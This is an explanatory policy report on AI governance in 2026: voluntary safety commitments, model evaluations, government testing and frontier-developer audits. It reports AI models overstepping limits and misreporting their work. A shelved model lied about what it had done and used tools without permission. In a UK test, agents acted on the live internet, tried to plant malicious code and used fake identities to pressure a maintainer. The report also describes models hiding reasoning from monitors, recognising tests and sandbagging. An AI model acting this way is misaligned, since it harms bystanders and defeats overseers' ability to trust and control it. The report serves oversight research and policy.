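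The promise about the board is the weakest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company says only that it "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet", so a company whose committee hasn't met by February can say that it tried. The companies also don't yet have a full definition of the "critical areas" that their controls should monitor, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

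#### No penalty and no enforcer

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. No agency is responsible for enforcing the accord, and a company that misses a deadline faces no fine. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name its members or specify its powers.

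The accord's signatories disagree with some of the president's circle about how much it settles. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord's text leaves room for later laws.

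A company could bind itself to the accord without waiting for Congress by copying the four commitments into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because the law requires it to follow that framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also apply to a developer that falsely announced it had an independent committee overseeing catastrophic risks. Unless companies take a step like this to bind themselves, the accord depends on reputation. That may have some force, since the signatures are public and 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

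### OpenAI shelves a model

The day before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen just short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

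Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company scrapped the release in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

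Testers found a problem, and the company cancelled the launch when it was weeks or even days away. This is good evidence that internal testing can change a decision worth a lot of money.

But it was a fairly easy case, because the safety problems were also defects in the product. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models, and it expected its next ones to be more capable than the one it had shelved. A harder case would be a model that customers love and that is dangerous mainly to other people. Outsiders also don't know what would have happened if Jain's team had objected and the chief executive had wanted to go ahead, which is when a board committee would matter most.

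The New York Times also reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of the emails behind that report, the executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI thus ignored one warning from its staff and, within months, acted on another. The Hugging Face attack and a summer of bad publicity came between the two, and it's hard to know how long a lesson learned from those events will last.

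### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic made its decision earlier in a model's life. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who writes that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. No incident had prompted the delay.

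Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models more powerful. The wait gives the checkers time to find problems before that work begins.

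The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put both measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one pre-training run but did not stop its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods.

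Waiting periods have more effect because they apply to each new model. The table gives the median delays, which Lifland describes as very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

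Amodei suggests making the longer wait a legal requirement. The second row is based on the generous assumption that it starts almost immediately and covers even small improvements.

Anthropic delayed pre-training mainly to gain time for security and alignment, so the figure of two to three days is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the weights, they will have been well worth it even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway. Judging that would require comparing the company's security in November with its security in January. The figure is, however, evidence against calling the delay a real slowdown. Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, so by its standard almost anything one company does alone will look minor.

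RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the six-week delay. All of these are still management's choices. Amodei attributes the delay to a standard that Anthropic had recently raised, and the company can lower that standard again.

### What commercial pressure predicts

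Even a well-meaning company has a financial reason to delay a release for less time than the public would want. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week, so a six-week delay costs $600 million. Suppose the delay would also cut the chance of an accident causing $100 billion in damage from 2% to 1%. On average, that saves the public 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than the delay costs. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, it saves only 1% of that, or $200 million, so the delay would leave it $400 million worse off on average.

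Competition makes this worse. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model during those six weeks, the public benefits less from the delay, but the company still bears the full loss. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions whose harm falls on the public, and wants legal liability and regulation to change those dynamics.

The sums in 2026 were much larger than in the example. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thinks public shareholders could interfere with those decisions. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30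 billion from private investors, who presumably want a return too.

Amodei answers that competition can also improve safety, in what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei also points out that Anthropic agreed to accept embedded evaluators before the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The accord's version is weaker, though, because an external auditor doesn't necessarily get the staff-like access of an embedded evaluator.

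Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy. To lead by example, Anthropic tries to stay at or near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them wouldn't be enough. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument for racing to stay there.

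The best evidence that restraint by individual companies has limits is that Amodei is asking for legislation, even though he has more reason than most to defend such restraint. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about much else, but both think the government should be able to block a dangerous release or an internal training run. Lifland expects officials' judgements to be contested and imperfect, but still prefers relying on them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

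### Doubts among employees and models for internal use only

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

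According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a company with honest checkers and a strong board committee could still approve a dangerous model, because the evidence they rely on would be wrong.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Two dozen mostly anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Mills's report shows that the disagreement involves far more than one or two unhappy people, and the companies didn't dismiss it in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold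 back even if that hurt the company.

Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones. Under an internal-only policy, a company could still sell business, science or mathematics products based on its best model, without giving customers unrestricted use of the model itself. This would make it much harder for a criminal to use the model to plan an attack and give the company more time to study the model before millions of people depend on it.

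It would do much less about a model that misbehaves on its own. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Mascellino also lists four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, as well as similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

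The policy could even weaken oversight. A planned release gives the company a deadline for finishing its tests, and California requires a public report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. Neither deadline applies to a model that is never released. The developer also has a strong reason to keep using such a model, because a powerful model is valuable for research, including research on the next model. A company that keeps its best models to itself should therefore need its board committee's approval for internal use, as it would for a release, and should let outsiders test those models before its own staff rely on them.

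## Testing a model before it is used or released

Most of the evidence about whether a model is safe to use comes from *evaluations*, which are tests of what it can do or how it behaves. A capability test might measure whether a model could break into a computer network when told to, while a behaviour test checks whether it would do so without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more experience of both than almost anyone outside the AI companies. UK AISI considers behaviour much harder to test, because the tester has to establish what a model will do when it gets the chance.

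### An evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little skill could use its new model to break into company networks. Testers can't measure that risk directly, so they build a *cyber range*, a simulated network, and hide a file in it. A run counts as a success if the model retrieves the file without human help. Before testing starts, the developer sets the success rate, say 20%, at which the model will need stronger safeguards. The choice of task matters a great deal because a high score may exaggerate the danger if, for example, the simulated network has no defenses that watch for intruders.

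The testers then try to get the model's best performance, which is called *elicitation*. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools, more time or extra tuning, and a determined criminal will try all of these. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to advance. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds in 16% of runs has a better than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

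Scores can also overstate or understate what a model can do. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models got credit in ways the testers hadn't intended. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Someone therefore has to read the records of the runs as well as the scores.

Next, the testers run the task with the safeguards off and again with them on. Suppose the model retrieves the file in 8 of 50 runs without safeguards and in none of 50 with them. The result without safeguards shows what someone who stole the weights or got past the filters could do. The result with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary customer could do.

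A model that succeeds in 8 of 50 runs has a measured success rate of 16%, which is below the 20% level, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, at 95% confidence. The developer would need about 400 runs at the same success rate to bring the top of that range below 20%. Unless the top of the range is below 20%, the developer should treat the model as having reached the level. It has to adopt this rule in advance, or it will be tempted to accept 16% as a pass and dismiss 24% as a fluke.

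### Who tests, when, with what access and for how long

| Choice | Cheap arrangement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer's own team | Mistakes that the team shares with the people who built the model |
| When | Once, just before release | Harm during internal use, and flaws that take months to repair |
| Access | The same as a customer's | What the model can do without safeguards, and the reasoning behind its actions |
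| How long | A few days | Rare failures, and abilities that take time to bring out |

These choices affect each other. Suppose each run takes ten hours and the testers can do 20 at once. Then 300 runs take a little over six days, and repeating them with safeguards on brings the total to twelve and a half. The presidential order of June 2026 asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). If the testers found a problem and repeated all the runs after the repair, the developer would have about five of those days to fix the model. A company that wants more time for repairs has to invite testers earlier, when the model is unfinished and the results may not apply to the final version.

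### What a clean record proves

The most reassuring result a tester can report is that nothing went wrong. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

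| Trials with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

After 300 trials without a failure, nobody can tell whether a model will never fail or will fail 100,000 times in ten million uses. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a minor fault, such as a rude answer, but not for help with a weapon.

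Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers wrote ten prompts and ran each one 30 times. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the highest failure rate compatible with their results is about 26%. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, recommends in its guidance on the statistics of evaluations that testers state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. Readers could then at least see what the testers had assumed.

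Differences between the tests and real use are a bigger problem, because running more trials doesn't fix them. Suppose 1% of real uses are long tasks with internet access, and the model fails in a tenth of those. Ten million uses would then include 10,000 failures, but testers who tried only short questions could run a million of them without seeing one. The 300 trials put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds of use the testers thought to try.

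### How government testers get access

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. New agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

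The 30-day review is voluntary, and the administration finalised its detailed framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

That second uncertainty matters to Britain, because UK AISI also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which can work well for years and then fail for the most important model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had access to the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government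 to widen access. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week. By October it was also testing Mythos 5.1, but the model was already in use.

The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. NIST already lists among its official tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which may make it reluctant to publish bad news about an American model.

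The two bodies' publications do give outsiders something to work with:

- UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.
- It also found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
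- With CAISI, it found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.
- CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, whose weights are public. It didn't need the developer's permission for that one.

Unpublished results from the other evaluations may still help companies fix their models, but customers can't use them, nor can state officials who want to check a developer's account.

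Both bodies are also trying to agree on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced that a network of government bodies had drawn up a list of shared practices for automated tests. CAISSI has drafted guidance on measuring *uplift*, the extra success people have at a task when a model helps them, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. A law that requires developers to test their models means very little without a description of an adequate test, so it will need documents like these.

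### Testing before the company's own staff use the model

AB 1, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company can use a model for months before its report on that model is due.

Testing before internal use has to cover different risks from testing before release. A company's own engineers are unlikely to ask the model for a biological weapon, but they may give it access to the company's code, its chips and perhaps the weights of other models. The testers therefore need to know whether it stays within its permissions during long tasks, whether it reports its work honestly, and how much damage it could do with the access it will have. They should test it with the tools staff will give it, because a model that is harmless in a chat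 window may behave differently when it has login credentials and a week to work on a task.

Deciding when to require an assessment is also difficult. Testing a model requires running it, so the law would have to allow use in a sealed environment before the assessment is complete. Models also change every few days during tuning, so a developer that had to assess every version would never finish, while an assessment of only the first version would soon be out of date. A workable rule might require a full assessment before a model first gets access to real company systems, and another whenever its abilities or access grow substantially. The embedded evaluators that AB 1 would assign to large developers could check that the company doesn't call real work "testing". Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether a bad result must stop the company, and a test of one model can't replace an audit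 of the whole company.

### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI discovered that some of the models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on simulated networks, which testers ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent went beyond the challenge and acted on the live internet. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation for defensive security work, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

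In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm. UK AISI acknowledged, however, that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

The testers had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, so the models hadn't broken out of anything. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full abilities, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. The behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it only when general security monitoring flagged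 unusual network traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

A test this small also can't establish precisely how often a model misbehaves. Nine bad runs out of 43 is 21%, which would normally put the true rate under those conditions between 11% and 35%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing wrong in a combined 44 runs. Each had only about nine runs, so any one of them could still misbehave in as many as 28% of runs.

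Companies' tests have gone wrong too. The four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems all happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while preparing records for an outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. UK AISI has searched around 40,000 of its own old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

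More outside testing means more places where people run powerful models without their normal filters, so testers need strict controls of their own. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that each challenge can be solved within the rules.

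### Models that recognise a test

Sealing off a test makes it safer but less realistic, and a model may notice. If the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, and the test will exaggerate the danger. It may also behave well because it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, in which case the test will hide the danger.

UK AISI encountered both effects when it investigated the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

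| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
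| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they appear. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack was difficult, so it might go ahead where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

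GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model claims to be in a simulation. The July incident is a strong reason to do so, because Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated. It argued, for example, that the project's maintainer was probably an AI too because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers use such tools. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than any other model tested, and they always favoured continuing the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and add that such excuses can also fool the software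 that companies use to monitor their models.

To find out whether Mythos 5 was simply confused, the researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

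Most of the other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, so a questionnaire about right and wrong is a poor substitute for watching a model work. The investigation is limited because it relies heavily on what the models wrote about their reasons, and nobody can yet confirm that those accounts are accurate.

Records of a model's ordinary work offer a check on its test results. If the model behaves better in tests than in daily use, it may be recognising the tests. The check is only partial, because some models suspect a simulation even when they are doing real work. The records also belong to the developer, and a tester who has access to a model for 30 days before launch won't normally see them.

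## Auditing the developer

An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices, based on information the public does not have. A tester runs the model and reports what it did. An auditor can also ask for records that a tester doesn't normally see, such as security logs and the minutes of the meeting where managers approved the model, and can interview the people who were there.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate has voted for a rule under which outside evaluators would test the strongest models for catastrophic risks. If a model helped people make weapons and engineers had been using it for three months without approval, a Massachusetts evaluator could find the weapons risk but would have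 no reason to find out about the missing approval. An Illinois auditor could discover the missing approval but still overlook the weapons risk if the company's own tests were poor. The Massachusetts provision may not become law. It is part of an economic development bill, the House version leaves it out, and the bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

Audits also provide the evidence needed for enforcement. SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their own safety frameworks, but California will learn of a violation only if someone reads the logs or speaks up. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without outside verification the state may end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

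### Why an audit covers the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Several of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI companies and would benefit if more companies had to hire auditors. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's estimates of costs and timing, though these authors are also among the few people who have done this work.

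Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", where an auditor judges one part of a company correctly and wrongly treats the result as true of the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses an internal research model with wider permissions.
- The company changes the settings after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
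- Each part is safe but the combination isn't. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat and still help someone who splits the task across several.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the weights aren't.

An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products, for example, could have given the company a good report just before its research agents attacked Hugging Face.

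To avoid such mistakes, the auditor examines the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of chip use may reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For instance, a reassuring safety report is less credible if its author's manager had announced the launch date before the report was written.

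### An audit, step by step

Suppose an audit firm has to check how a developer controls its own staff's use of new models. The steps below follow the procedure Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the details are invented.

1. *Scope.* The contract lists the risks, models and departments that the auditor will examine, and gives a reason for anything left out. A narrow scope is an easy way for a company to get a clean report, so the auditor needs the right to widen it if something suspicious turns up.
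2. *Standard.* The auditor decides what counts as a pass before looking at the evidence. Here, the company's framework requires the head of safety to approve a model before staff use it for real work. The auditor may also have to apply a law or a technical standard. Nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so the auditor will have to work out some of them.
3. *Access.* The company provides approval records, system logs and staff to interview. The auditor reads the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop.
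4. *Evidence.* The auditor compares the approvals with the logs. One model was in use from 3 March, but the head of safety approved it on 10 March, so the company seems to have broken its rule for a week. Interviews may show whether this was a slip or a habit.
5. *Reply.* The company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. It might prove that the model was in a sealed test environment that week, which its rule allows. The auditor keeps a record of the objection and the answer to it.
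6. *Opinion.* The report sets out the scope, the conclusions, the reasons for them and how confident the auditor is. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence similarly has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.
7. *Publication.* The board gets the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a version without the trade secrets and security details.
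8. *Follow-up.* The auditor checks that the company has fixed the problems, and withdraws or downgrades the opinion if the facts behind it change.

Follow-up matters more for AI than for most audited products because models and settings change often. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They would review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, and add a review after a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that change from day to day.

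### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week review and a three-year investigation can both produce a report titled "independent audit". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much checking an auditor's opinion is based on. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
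|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with and without filters; some documents and written statements from the company | There are no glaring problems with this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of chip use and decisions; interviews across the company | The practices examined match the company's policies | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
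| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | There are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records on all hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

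They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for any developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that have had a system within three months of the best during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for situations as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

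Audits at AAL-1 were already about the best anyone had done. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first at that level.

The recommendation is modest, because audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are unlikely to detect deliberate fraud. They should still catch a lot of carelessness, which played a large part in the incidents of 2026. For example, a patient outsider might have found the configuration mistake that connected Claude models to the internet. But AAL-1 covers only one system and relies mostly on what the company says about itself, which is too little for a developer whose most powerful models are used only internally. AAL-2 should be the minimum for those companies, and they can easily afford it.

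### Checking that the weights are secure

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are secure. This claim is too vague to audit, so the developer and the auditor first agree on a more exact one, that two people approve every copy of the weights and that a skilled criminal group could not steal them.

For an AAL-1 audit, the auditor spends three weeks on the company's main model. The auditor reads the security policy, looks at a chart of who is responsible for what, and interviews the head of security, who signs a statement that staff follow the two-person rule. The auditor will probably notice if the documents contradict each other or the policy has no rule for contractors. Otherwise the auditor can conclude only that the controls look reasonable as the company described them, because nobody outside the company has checked that they work.

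During an audit lasting several months, an AAL-2 auditor asks for the log of copies, which has 2,000 entries for the past year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds two approvals for each. By the method used for clean test records, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, or nearly 100 copies without proper approval.

The sample is good evidence about the staff's habits, but it could miss the one copy that a thief needs to make. The auditor would have to check 1,900 of 2,000 entries to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one. It makes more sense to have a program check the whole log and save the auditor's time for work that needs judgement.

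A thief might also avoid the log, so the auditor can compare the log with records of network traffic. If the weights take up 800 gigabytes, any transfer of that size should match an approved copy. Finally, a specialist security firm tries to break in and reach the weights.

If all this goes well, the AAL-2 auditor can report that every logged copy had two approvals, that no large transfer was unexplained, and that a skilled team failed to reach the weights in, say, four weeks. That report is far more useful than the AAL-1 opinion. But the auditor still has to assume that the company hasn't altered its records, and can't rule out a thief who sends the file out slowly in small pieces. A foreign intelligence service could also be much more skilled than the hired team. An auditor would need the continuous monitoring of AAL-3 to say much about a patient insider.

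### What the laws require

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. One is in independent verification of safety claims, and another is the lack of legal powers to get access to models.

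Illinois has gone furthest in requiring developers to have audits. SB 315 requires a yearly audit and sets rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. But the law requires only a compliance audit, which is narrower than the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. If a developer's framework is vague, the auditor has little basis for requesting better safeguards. A yearly audit also lags behind releases, since a developer that releases a new model every two months will release about six between audits.

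The penalty under SB 315 gives companies little reason to pay for a thorough audit. A first violation costs at most $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. A company that cared only about money might prefer the cheapest audit the law accepts, or even none in the first year.

California has started by regulating the auditors. By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). One new law, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for *independent verification organisations*, the firms that would check AI developers. It works alongside AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and, as Transparency Coalition describes it, bans anyone not on the register from offering or carrying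 out an AI audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so until another law does, California will regulate a service that developers can decline to buy. A second concern is who writes the standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* described a plan for a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to create voluntary standards. Industry experts know what is practical, but their employers would benefit from a standard that is easy to meet.

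Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and a licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

The federal FRONTIER Act would set national standards for audits. If Congress made those standards a minimum that states could exceed, Illinois could keep its yearly audit. The Great American AI Act could suspend that audit, because its three-year block on state laws would start when it becomes law, according to Newsweek. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027 and the block covered SB 315, Illinois would lose the first two years of audits, due in 2028 and 2029.

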